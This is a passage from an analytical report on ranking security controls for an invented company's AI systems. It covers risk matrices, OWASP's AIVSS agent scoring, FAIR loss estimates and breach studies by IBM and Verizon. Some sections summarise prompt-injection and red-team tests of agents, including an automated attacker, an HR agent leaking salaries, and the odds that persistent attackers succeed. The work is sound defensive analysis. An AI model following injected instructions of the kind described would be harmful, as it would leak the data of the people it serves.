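| B (support) | 3 | $100 |
| C (coding) | 30 | $400 |
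| D (documents) | 2 | $50 |
| E (news) | 1 | $0 |

The cost of any order is the sum of each system's daily loss multiplied by the day the engineer finishes it. To find the cheapest order, the company divides each of the five systems' daily loss by its days of work and goes from the highest result to the lowest. That gives B, D, C, A, E, with a total loss of $14,910. The reverse order is the worst and costs $18,220, so getting the order right saves at most $3,310.

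Now suppose the engineer spends ten days ranking the systems before starting. Delaying all five by ten days, at a total of $560 a day, costs $5,600. The company would lose less by starting at once, even in the worst possible order. The best reply to the complaint that a baseline needs a ranking of its own is that, for short, simple work, a careful ranking can cost more than it saves.

The result depends on the work being short. If every task took ten times as long, the gap between the best and worst orders would grow to $33,100, while ten days of ranking would still cost $5,600. A large organisation that needs a year to install its baseline should therefore think about the order before starting. Even in the small example, one day of rough ranking would cost $560 and probably pay for itself, unless the engineer's first guess was close.

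Doing the easiest work first can also make progress look better than it is. If the engineer begins with A, E, D and B, the company can report after seven days that 80% of its AI systems have their own credentials. But C accounts for $400 of the $560 daily loss, so 71% of the original exposure would remain. The day spent on E would not have reduced the expected loss.

Some controls avoid most of this problem because the company can install them everywhere at once. If it manages its developers' laptops centrally, it could send all 300 a setting that delays new software packages. The company would be wise to try it on a few laptops first in case it breaks something, but the order of the rest would hardly matter. A refund limit is different because someone has to decide what limit is reasonable for B and then test it.

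The company can start with the controls that it can apply widely and cheaply, putting them in a rough order if the work will take more than a few days. Meanwhile, it can look for threats that these controls don't stop, such as a persuasive email to B or a hostile instruction in code that C reads. The controls for those threats will need more thought and money, and the company will have to rank them.

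## Whether risk scores put AI systems in the right order

People who rank uses, vendors or agents need a score that puts them in roughly the right order, while people who want a baseline first doubt that an early ranking is worth the delay. The four views also differ on what predicts loss: the harm a use might do, the number of systems that share a supplier, an agent's permissions, or ordinary weaknesses such as old keys. They differ, too, on how much it matters if the first ranking is wrong, because monitoring data might correct it as the logs cover more of the organisation's AI activity.

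Organisations score risks in three main ways. They can place each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, calculate a weighted technical score, or estimate the loss in money.

### Likelihood times impact

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. An assessor puts each risk in a band on both axes and, in the common version, multiplies the band numbers:

score = likelihood band × impact band

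Suppose the invented company uses these bands:

| Band | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 10–50% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Over 50% | Over $1 million |

It is considering two new systems, a tool that writes up meeting notes and an assistant for the payroll team:

| System | Chance of failure | Cost | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
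| Meeting notes | 12% | $110,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $13,200 |
| Payroll | 9% | $900,000 | 1 × 2 = 2 | $81,000 |

The notes tool gets twice the score, although its expected loss is less than a sixth as large. This is because 9% and 12% fall in different bands, while $110,000 and $900,000 fall in the same one.

The same cutoffs also distort the choice of controls. Lowering the notes tool's chance of failure from 12% to 9% would halve its score but save only $3,300 a year. Cutting the cost of a payroll failure from $900,000 to $150,000 would save $67,500 a year but leave the score at 2. A manager who measured progress by score would therefore buy the first control, even though it saves much less.

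### Cox's case against matrices

Better bands would fix the ranking of these two systems, but not matrices in general. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many pairs get the same rating, and others come out in the wrong order.

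The argument starts from a modest requirement called weak consistency, which means that every risk in a red cell (the top category) should be larger than every risk in a green cell (the bottom category). Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, gives this definition and explains the proofs.

Now suppose a red cell and a green cell share an edge. All the risks equal in size to the one at the middle of that edge lie on a curve:

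likelihood × impact = constant

The curve slopes downwards because, if two failures have the same expected loss, the more severe one must be less likely. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across the shared edge. Part of the green cell then lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. A matrix that meets the requirement therefore cannot have red next to green, and it needs at least three colours.

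Cox adds two more requirements. A steady rise in likelihood and impact should not jump from green to red without passing through another colour, and risks of equal size should get the same colour at the green and red extremes. Only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 grid meets all of Cox's requirements. It colours the lowest-likelihood row and the lowest-impact column green, the cell with the highest likelihood and impact red, and the other three cells yellow.

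Even that scheme ranks some larger risks below smaller ones. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds. A risk with a likelihood just under 1/3 and an impact of 1 is green, though its size (likelihood times impact) is almost 0.33. The middle cell is yellow, and the smallest risks in it are about 0.11.

Another problem with the company's own grid is that its top impact band has no ceiling, so a risk with a higher expected loss can get a lower score. A 9% chance of losing $20 million scores 3, with an expected loss of $1.8 million, while a 60% chance of losing $1.2 million scores 9, with an expected loss of $720,000.

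Cox's harshest finding concerns lists on which the likely failures are cheap and the expensive ones are rare. On such a list a matrix can do worse than chance. Here is an invented example for a 2×2 grid that divides likelihood at 50% and cost at $500,000:

| Chance | Cost | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| 60% | $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| 15% | $600,000 | Medium | $90,000 |

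Both risks rated medium are smaller than the one rated low, so the grid gets every comparison between medium and low wrong, while a coin toss would get about half right. The risks of AI systems could easily follow this pattern, for example if B had frequent small refund frauds and C had a rare but very expensive takeover.

Organisations also draw their risk matrices badly. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum industry magazine, reports that most of the papers examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), a survey of these faults, concludes that organisations should switch to fully quantitative estimates.

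### What defenders of matrices reply

Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, accepts most of Cox's findings but thinks they describe bad practice. Talbot is a risk consultant who promotes software for customising matrices. The reply makes several points:

- Multiplying the bands is a misuse that sets a matrix up to fail.
- Critics test badly designed grids in isolation, while a competent assessor first studies threats, past losses and the effect on the business.
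- Under ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, an organisation decides what to spend in a later evaluation, not from the cell.
- Few organisations need to compare hundreds of risks. Talbot usually merges such lists into 30 to 50, and finds that treating the ten worst also takes care of the next twenty.

Cox, as Talbot points out, recommended using matrices with caution and didn't call for abolishing them.

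These replies don't correct the payroll assistant's ranking. Both systems are in the same impact band and the notes tool is in the higher likelihood band, so any sensible way of combining the bands, with or without multiplication, would rank the notes tool higher. A later evaluation would catch the error only if it covered the payroll assistant, and a busy team might evaluate only systems scoring 4 or more. Talbot also argues that many successful organisations use matrices, but unsuccessful ones may use them just as often.

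A better defence of risk matrices is that they are convenient. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says they are useful because they quickly direct senior managers to the most significant issues without too much detail. It also helps to define the levels on each axis carefully. In a comment on the blog post about Cox's theorem, Glen Alleman describes a crewed spaceflight programme that defined all five levels of each axis in engineering terms for each class of risk. The company could similarly define impact for B as a number of wrong refunds.

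Defenders of matrices can also point out that the usual alternative, unaided judgement, has its own faults. In *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*, Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues (2016) examined how people rate information security risks. The sum of probability and severity explained 54.0% or 38.4% of the variation in a person's ratings, depending on how the researchers measured risk. Allowing for multiplication as well explained only another 1.5 or 2.4 percentage points. People who add in this way will rate a risk with scores of 5 and 1 the same as a risk with two 3s, although the products are 5 and 9. Sommestad and colleagues conclude that procedures such as matrices have a role in correcting this.

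A risk matrix only helps if people can read it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 people compared hypothetical flood risks. Readers of a matrix did not always do better than readers of a short text. Each likelihood band was about five times as high as the one below, and labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 improved understanding. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the same Cambridge research group, says that people using the redesigned grid got 11 of 18 comparison questions right. That is better than with the older designs, but people still got seven wrong, and managers make such comparisons every time they use a matrix.

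### OWASP's score for agents

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. OWASP, the open security community behind the AI Exchange, has extended CVSS to agents. Version 0.8 of its AI vulnerability scoring system (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do.

An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, links to other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The score then follows from two formulas:

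uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown a working attack, and 0.5 if nobody has. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose a flaw that lets customers inject instructions into B has a CVSS score of 5.0. An assessor scores B 1 each for autonomy and language, 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability and opacity, and 0 for everything else. The factors add up to 4, so the uplift is 5 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.94 and the final score is 6.9, the top of the medium band. A colleague who scores context 1 instead of 0.5 gets 7.2, which is in the high band. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal and acting on differences between bands, so this half-point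 disagreement could change what the company does.

Controls can lower the score by only about a third. If B's refund cap counts as strong mitigation, the score is multiplied by 0.67 and drops from 6.9 to 4.6. It would drop no further even if the cap removed 95% of the expected loss. OWASP justifies the limit by arguing that no control can cover every way an agent might behave, but it calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their controls work.

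OWASP also publishes a worked score for a scenario in each of its ten risk categories. All ten scores assume weak controls and a demonstrated attack. In December 2025, OWASP separately asked its contributors to rank the categories.

| Risk | CVSS | AIVSS | Place in the contributors' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the agent that directs others | 9.4 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
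| Supply chain | 9.3 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Access control | 8.7 | 9.7 | Top |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | Low |
| Impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Control of critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 | Near the top |
| Corrupted memory | 5.8 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | Near the top |

The ten scenarios' CVSS scores span more than seven points, but their AIVSS scores span fewer than three. Seven of the ten are rated critical and, by OWASP's own rule, should count as tied. This clustering is hard to avoid because the formula's uplift closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. With the usual threat multiplier and no controls, an agent with a 1 on every factor scores at least 9.7 for any flaw, however trivial.

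OWASP says the uplift can significantly reorder findings. In OWASP's own examples, the uplift separates two tied risks and swaps one neighbouring pair, cascading failures and impersonation, but otherwise leaves the CVSS order unchanged.

Goal manipulation ranks last by score but near the top in the survey, partly because the scored scenario is mild. In it, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The score would have been much higher if the attacker had steered an agent that runs commands. AIVSS rates a particular flaw in a particular setting, so the company shouldn't read the table as a general ranking of threats.

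It doesn't rank whole systems either. OWASP warns against averaging the scores, because a step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. To compare B with C, the company would need its own rule, such as comparing the worst flaw in each. The most useful advice in OWASP's guide is that patching a flaw will do little if its uplift is much larger than its CVSS score, and that the organisation should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead.

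### Estimates in money

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a widely used method for estimating losses in money. For attacks, its basic calculation is:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average cost of a success

The cost includes the direct damage and whatever follows from other people's reactions, such as fines or lost customers. Since nobody knows these figures exactly, analysts give a range for each and let a computer simulate many possible years:

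1. The program draws a number of attempts and a chance of success from their ranges.
2. It draws how many attempts succeed, gives each success a cost from the cost range, and adds up the year's loss.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and reports how often each size of loss occurred.

Suppose analysts expect 20 to 100 attempts a year to hijack B, each with a 1–5% chance of success and a cost of $5,000 to $100,000 if it succeeds. For simplicity, every value in a range is equally likely. The average annual loss is 60 × 3% × $52,500 = $94,500, but about a quarter of the simulated years have no loss. A first year without losses would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

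Ranges also show how certain the order is. If B's expected loss could be anywhere from $50,000 to $150,000 and D's anywhere from $20,000 to $100,000, B's is larger in 84% of random draws from the two ranges. A matrix might put the two systems in the same cell or in different ones, but it wouldn't show this uncertainty either way.

The simulation adds no evidence to the analysts' estimates. If B really faces 1,000 attempts a year and they assumed a different number, all 10,000 runs will be wrong. Analysts also have to specify which losses occur together, or the simulation will understate the bad years that a shared vendor can cause. Its main advantages over a matrix are that other people can see and dispute the assumptions, and that the result is in the same unit as the price of a control.

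### Why the riskiest system need not come first

As the earlier choice between refund approvals for B and a filter repair for D showed, the best control to buy may protect the lower-ranked system. Dividing the loss a control removes by its cost makes such choices easier to compare. Suppose new estimates put B's expected loss at $400,000 and D's at $150,000, and the company has found one possible control for each:

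| System | Expected loss | Cost of control | Share of loss removed | Loss removed | Saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $400,000 | $80,000 | 10% | $40,000 | $0.50 |
| D | $150,000 | $30,000 | 60% | $90,000 | $3.00 |

B's control costs twice what it saves, so the company should buy D's and look for a cheaper way to protect B.

This choice doesn't depend on precise figures. D's control would still pay for itself if it removed only 20% of the loss, and it would beat B's as long as it removed more than 10%. An estimate can be good enough to choose between two controls even if it is too rough to rank ten systems. Matrix scores can't be used for this comparison because they include neither a control's cost nor the amount of loss it removes.

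Savings per dollar can mislead when controls differ greatly in size. A $100 settings change that saves $1,000 returns $10 per dollar but prevents far less loss than D's control. A company with a fixed budget can work down the list from the best return, then check whether a different combination would save more within the budget.

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled a company that can pay to reduce the chance of a breach. They proved that, under two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces that chance, the company's total spending should never exceed 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss.

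The reason is easiest to see when each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the loss that remains. If the expected loss is E, the spending is z and the rate of reduction is a, the company's total cost is:

z + E × e^(−az)

This is lowest when z = ln(aE) ÷ a. As a share of the expected loss, that z is ln(aE) ÷ (aE), which is never more than 1/e. If the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

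Gordon and Loeb also found that securing the most exposed system can be a poor use of money. Under one set of their assumptions, spending helps little when a breach is almost certain. For example, suppose a $100,000 control squares the probability of a breach that would cost $1 million. For a system with a 50% chance of a breach, the control lowers the chance to 25% and the expected loss by $250,000. For a system with a 90% chance, it lowers the chance only to 81% and the expected loss by $90,000, which is less than the control costs.

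The 37% limit assumes that the company cares only about average losses, that the size of the loss is fixed, that spending changes only the probability of a loss, and that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Real controls often break the last assumption. If one product costs $90,000 and prevents an entire expected loss of $100,000, and nothing cheaper works at all, spending 90% of the expected loss is sensible. A control can also be a bad buy below the limit, as the $80,000 control is for B, where the limit is about $147,000.

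### How far raters and experts agree

All three methods depend on judgements that differ from person to person. Cox warned that two users of a matrix may give the same risk opposite ratings. Kaganovich and Chuvakin's guide treats the screening of job candidates differently from OMB's memorandum, as the ranking by use showed. Raters also avoid the ends of a scale. Talbot cites a finding by the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard that 75% of the scores chosen for information technology projects were 3 or 4. Talbot thinks this mostly reflects reality, because companies have usually dealt with their worst risks and don't list trivial ones. But if most systems get a 3 or a 4, the scores do little to put them in order.

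The average ratings of the ten risks in AIVSS were similarly bunched, covering at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are closely connected. The averages could also be close because contributors ranked the risks in conflicting ways and their differences cancelled out.

The fullest recent attempt to rank AI security work is a survey by Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and researchers counted the existing efforts on each project. The team then calculated:

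cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions it had given the experts. Four of the results show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 (highest) | 0.18 |
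| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Public collection of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 (highest) |

In the published scores, only the auditing protocols rank in the top ten projects for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The listed projects are for governments, researchers and the whole industry, so the invented company can't use the list to choose between B and D.

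A few changed ratings could alter the exact order. Across 68 projects, the standard deviation of the experts' ratings on the original scale averaged 0.89 and ranged from 0.50 to 1.34, so experts often differed by a point. The conversion magnifies such differences at the top of the scale. If one expert changes a 4 to a 5, the project's average rises by at least 6.4 points. The first and tenth projects are 11.7 points apart, so two such changes could move the tenth above the first.

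Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and recruitment through professional networks may have affected the results. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, and they disclose that the company could profit from recommendations on auditing and attack testing. RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for bias toward those recommendations.

Expert rankings also change. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language models moved "excessive agency" (more power or freedom than a system needs) from sixth place to third. A company can't tell from the ranking alone whether the threat grew as companies deployed more agents or the experts changed their minds about an old threat.

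### A test of whether a score works

A risk score is useful if following it prevents more loss than ranking systems by a simpler method, such as counting each system's permissions or asking a manager to guess. To test this, a company could have two teams score the same systems separately, fix the scores in advance, and record each system's losses over the next year. Researchers could then take every pair of systems with unequal losses and count how often the one with the higher score had the larger losses. A result near 50% would be no better than chance. They should also run this test on the simpler methods.

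If a company protects the highest-scored systems first, a good risk score may look useless, because the controls prevent the losses it predicted. Researchers could avoid this by choosing at random which of several similarly scored systems get a control first. They could also run the same attacks on copies of all the systems before anyone adds controls, but that would measure how easily the attacks succeed, not how often criminals try them.

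One company would rarely have enough failures to check its risk scores. Five systems that each have a 2% chance of a serious failure a year would produce about one every ten years. A thousand such systems across many companies would produce about 20 a year, so companies would have to pool their scores and losses.

This kind of checking is uncommon. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple scoring models can beat intuition when somebody checks their predictions against reality, but that organisations often use scores without checking them. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and Talbot, defending matrices fifteen years later, found no evidence linking their use to an organisation's long-term survival. OWASP's plan to collect reports on how well controls work could help provide this evidence for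 AI if organisations also report the scores they gave beforehand and the losses that followed.

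## What incidents and attack tests show about where losses arise

A company with few AI failures of its own can learn from breach studies and attack tests done elsewhere. Breach studies cover real losses but usually include little about the system that failed, while attack tests describe the system in detail but involve no real losses. Neither kind of study was designed to show whether the use case, the vendor, the agent's access or a missing basic control best predicts a loss, so comparing these factors relies on figures that researchers collected for other purposes.

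### IBM's survey of breached companies

The 2026 edition of IBM's annual study of breach costs covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute conducted the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it (IBM, 2026). *Policy without control* (2026), Emerging Europe's analysis of the results, adds that the researchers held 3,558 interviews and that the findings are favourable to the identity, encryption and automation products that IBM sells.

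Of the 602 organisations, 21% (about 126) reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. IBM's more widely advertised figure, that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", doesn't help a company decide which of its own AI systems to secure, because it covers breaches in which criminals used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware.

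Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, not at random. According to the previous edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), this means nobody can calculate a margin of error. The researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did, and they believed their sample leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes. They also extrapolated costs instead of taking them from accounts. Emerging Europe points out that the same limits apply to the 2026 edition. Each year's sample contains different organisations, so part of the rise from 13% to 21% may reflect who took part.

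### Missing access controls

The most quoted finding is that 92% of the organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls for their AI, such as multifactor authentication or role-based permissions. This figure alone doesn't show that missing controls make incidents more likely, because the share of organisations lacking them may be just as high among those without incidents.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) supplies a rough comparison, because it says that only 40% of all the breached organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If both questions meant the same thing, the 602 organisations divide like this:

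| Access controls on AI | AI incident | No AI incident | Total | Share with an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 10 | 231 | 241 | 4% |
| Not reported | 116 | 245 | 361 | 32% |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 | 21% |

Organisations without the controls were about eight times as likely to have had an AI incident. This is the best available figure in support of starting with basic controls, but the direction of the difference is more believable than its size. Staff who have just dealt with an incident are more likely to call their controls inadequate, and organisations that restrict access to AI may also be more careful in other ways that prevent incidents. However, an organisation that runs no AI would report neither controls nor incidents, which makes the controls look less useful than they are.

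IBM's 92% figure also supports two views because it doesn't distinguish an intruder who logged in with a stolen password from an agent that had too many permissions. If the invented company stops B from reading correspondence it doesn't need, it has both applied a basic control and reduced an agent's access.

The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services that run AI, at 27% each. IBM concludes that the problem usually lay in the systems around the model rather than in the choice of model. It also found similar incident rates for open-source and vendor-supplied models. This suggests that buying AI from a vendor is not dangerous in itself, but the rates don't measure how badly several systems fail together when they share a vendor.

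### What the breaches cost

The average breach cost $4.99 million. IBM also gives an average for each kind of AI incident, which Emerging Europe lists:

| Kind of incident | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model's answers) | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million |
| Malicious model | $4.94 million |
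| Model evasion (inputs that make a model misjudge them) | $4.72 million |
| Compromised connection, application or plug-in | $4.37 million |

The two most expensive kinds of AI incident exploit the model itself, while the two most common exploit the systems around it. The total loss from each kind is its cost per incident multiplied by its frequency. Prompt injection would have to make up about 24% of AI incidents to cost as much in total as cloud misconfigurations, which make up 27%.

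These averages rest on few cases. If 27% of the 126 organisations reported a kind of incident, its average comes from about 34 organisations, so replacing one ordinary case with a $40 million breach would raise that average by about $1 million. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

Some published figures on AI breaches cover more than breaches that affected an AI model or application. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for the others. The overall average of $4.99 million implies that about 46% of the breaches involved AI, more than twice the 21% that affected an AI model or application. The larger group presumably includes breaches in which criminals used AI or employees used tools that their employer had not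 approved.

IBM also estimates how much breach costs vary with different factors. Breaches through the supply chain cost $227,250 more than average, and organisations with good identity and access management paid $225,622 less. The first figure is a reason to start with vendors and the second is a reason to start with access or basic controls, but they are almost the same size, and each is less than 5% of the average cost. IBM measured each factor separately, so the figures do not show cause and should not be added together.

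IBM's data can show that a control is associated with cheaper breaches, but not whether it makes breaches rarer, which a company choosing controls also needs to know. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so a control that prevented breaches completely would remove its users from the sample.

The industry made a larger difference. Healthcare breaches averaged $6.64 million, a third above the overall average, and financial services breaches averaged $6.29 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). This supports starting with the most harmful uses, but only modestly, because an industry is a crude guide to what its systems do. Location mattered more than any of these factors, with American breaches averaging $11.5 million. IBM counts what a breach costs the organisation, so its figures would leave out most of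 the harm to an applicant whom A wrongly rejected.

### Verizon's collection of breaches

A much larger collection comes from the telecoms company Verizon, which also sells security services. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The team calls this a sample of convenience and warns that common kinds of breach, such as ransomware, may be overrepresented. For this edition it also collected cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns, so comparisons with earlier years need care.

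The breaches in Verizon's data involve every kind of computer system, and the figures on AI mainly concern how attackers and employees use it. The data can therefore show how organisations in general lose data, but any claim that AI systems fail in the same way is an inference. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) also notes that the data predate the latest frontier models.

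Excluding breaches caused by mistakes and misuse by insiders, attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, by phishing in 16% and by abusing credentials in 13%. They abused credentials at some stage, including first entry, in 39%. Of the flaws organisations found that were on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited, they had fully repaired only 26%, down from 38% a year earlier. The median repair took 43 days.

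These are ordinary weaknesses, and criminals' use of AI has so far mostly produced more attacks of familiar kinds. Hylender and colleagues examined Anthropic's records of 793 malicious users the company had acted against. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted techniques they observed were rare, meaning that at most one known hacking tool already used them. This supports the case for basic controls, although the records come from one AI company and cover only users it caught.

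### What counts as a supplier breach

Third parties played a part in 48% of Verizon's breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. At first sight, nearly half of all losses arise at suppliers. But Verizon counts a breach as involving a third party in any of these cases:

- The attacker exploited a flaw or a hidden back door in a supplier's software on the victim's own machines.
- The supplier held the victim's data.
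- The attacker broke into the supplier and used its connection to reach the victim.

The first case includes most breaches that began with a software flaw, and these could make up more than half of the 48%. By this definition, a customer who leaves purchased software unpatched for six months has a supplier problem, but the obvious remedy is a basic control, installing the patch. People who would start with vendors are thinking of something closer to the other two cases, so a breakdown of the 48% would help them more than the total.

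Many breaches support more than one view of where losses arise. Hylender and colleagues traced many of the publicised cloud breaches of 2025 to missing multifactor authentication, old credentials or excessive permissions. The Drift theft began at a vendor, relied on stolen tokens and did the most damage where those tokens had wide access. A researcher who assigns it to a single category is choosing which view it supports.

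Some basic controls also take much longer to fix than others. Third parties took about a month to fix half of the cloud accounts that lacked proper multifactor authentication, but almost eight months to do the same for weak passwords and excessive permissions. The team suggests that this is because cloud services divide permissions so finely that it is hard to define an excessive one. A company that counts narrower access among its quick basic controls may find that it takes longer than expected.

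Narrower access may still be worth the wait. Verizon examined 157 known techniques that intruders use to steal credentials or gain more powerful ones once they are inside a network. Managing privileges would help against about 65% of them, better configuration against 33%, password policies against 30% and patches against 10%. But these percentages give every technique equal weight, regardless of how often criminals use it.

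### Tools that nobody approved

Some losses come from AI that employees use without approval and that is therefore missing from the inventory. In IBM's study, 43% of organisations had incidents involving this "shadow AI", up from 20% a year earlier, and 49% of these incidents led to data loss or compromise. Only 29% of organisations regularly checked for unapproved tools, according to Emerging Europe.

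Verizon's records from software that monitors data leaving a company show a similar pattern. Of the people who used AI services on company devices, 67% did so through non-company accounts, and source code was what they most often sent to outside AI tools. In the invented company, a developer who pastes code into a personal chatbot account could leak it even if C is perfectly secure.

### Whether the model or its permissions matter more

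Attack tests have one advantage over breach studies, which is that researchers can change one feature and hold the rest still. Hofer, Fischer and Baader (2026), in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, tested models in four kinds of agent. They work for Snyk, a company that sells security software. An automated attacker with a fixed computing budget revised its attempts after each failure, and wherever possible the test software checked what the agent had actually done. The team then combined the success rates with its own ratings of impact into a score from 0 to 1,000, where a lower score is safer. These were the results on 16 August 2026:

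| OpenAI model | Overall risk score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 136 |
| GPT-5 | 221 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 316 |

For the safest model, the team also published a score for each kind of agent:

| Agent running GPT-5.6 Terra | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Chatbot with no tools | 152 |
| Personal assistant with email and banking | 108 |
| Coding agent with a shell | 100 |
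| HR agent with employee records | 91 |

The worst model scored 3.8 times as high as the best, while the worst kind of agent scored 1.7 times as high as the best. On these figures, the model mattered more than the kind of agent, and the riskiest kind of agent could only talk. Both findings weaken the case for starting with agents.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the chat tests include failures such as writing harmful content or reproducing copyrighted text, which are very different from losing a customer database. The kinds of agent also differ in their tasks and data, not only in their tools.

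More importantly, the test relies mostly on the model for security. The HR agent's lookup tool would return any employee's salary, and the only safeguard was an instruction telling the model to refuse. This is a sensible way to measure models, but a permission check in the tool would have stopped the salary leaks whichever model the agent used. Hofer and colleagues did not vary the permissions, so their results cannot show what changing them would achieve.

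Other experiments kept the same model but changed its permissions or limits. Removing secret keys stopped the leaks by Goel's agent, and RATION's firm limits cut successful attacks on open-ended tasks almost sixfold. When Korgul and colleagues compared models, a little over three times as many attacks succeeded against the weakest as against the strongest. These experiments used different tasks and attacks, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that permissions and limits can matter at least as much as the choice of model.

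The two also work on different parts of the expected loss. A better model lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and a tighter permission lowers what the attacker gains. Suppose B faces 1,000 attempts a year, and that an attacker who succeeds takes $400 without a cap on refunds or $50 with one. The figures are invented:

| Attempts that succeed | Expected loss without a cap | Expected loss with a $50 cap |
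|---|---|---|
| 4% (weaker model) | $16,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% (stronger model) | $4,000 | $500 |

The stronger model saves $12,000 a year if the company has no cap but only $1,500 if it has one. The ranking of the two controls therefore depends on what the company has already done.

### Low success rates and persistent attackers

About 3.2% of the attempts in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe succeeded. That sounds low, but a stranger can email B as often as she likes. If every attempt had an independent 3.2% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

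1 − 0.968^100 ≈ 96%

With a model four times as resistant, the figure would still be 55%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones. Still, a good model seems more likely to delay a determined attacker than to stop one, which supports OWASP's advice to plan for injections that get through.

Competition results and automated scores also go out of date. As newer models resist more attacks, success rates approach zero and the test stops distinguishing between models. Hofer and colleagues plan to respond with stronger attackers and harder tasks. A model's score may then get worse even though the model hasn't changed, so a company should compare only scores from the same version of a test.

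Success rates also don't measure how often criminals attempt attacks. E might fail a test more often than B, but few people would bother to attack a tool that summarises public news.

### Counts without a denominator

Incident databases collect reports of failures, and it is tempting to protect whatever appears in them most often. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents involving agents and 10 involving hiring tools:

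| | Incidents in a year | Systems in use | Incidents per 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 40 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Hiring tools | 10 | 500 | 2 |

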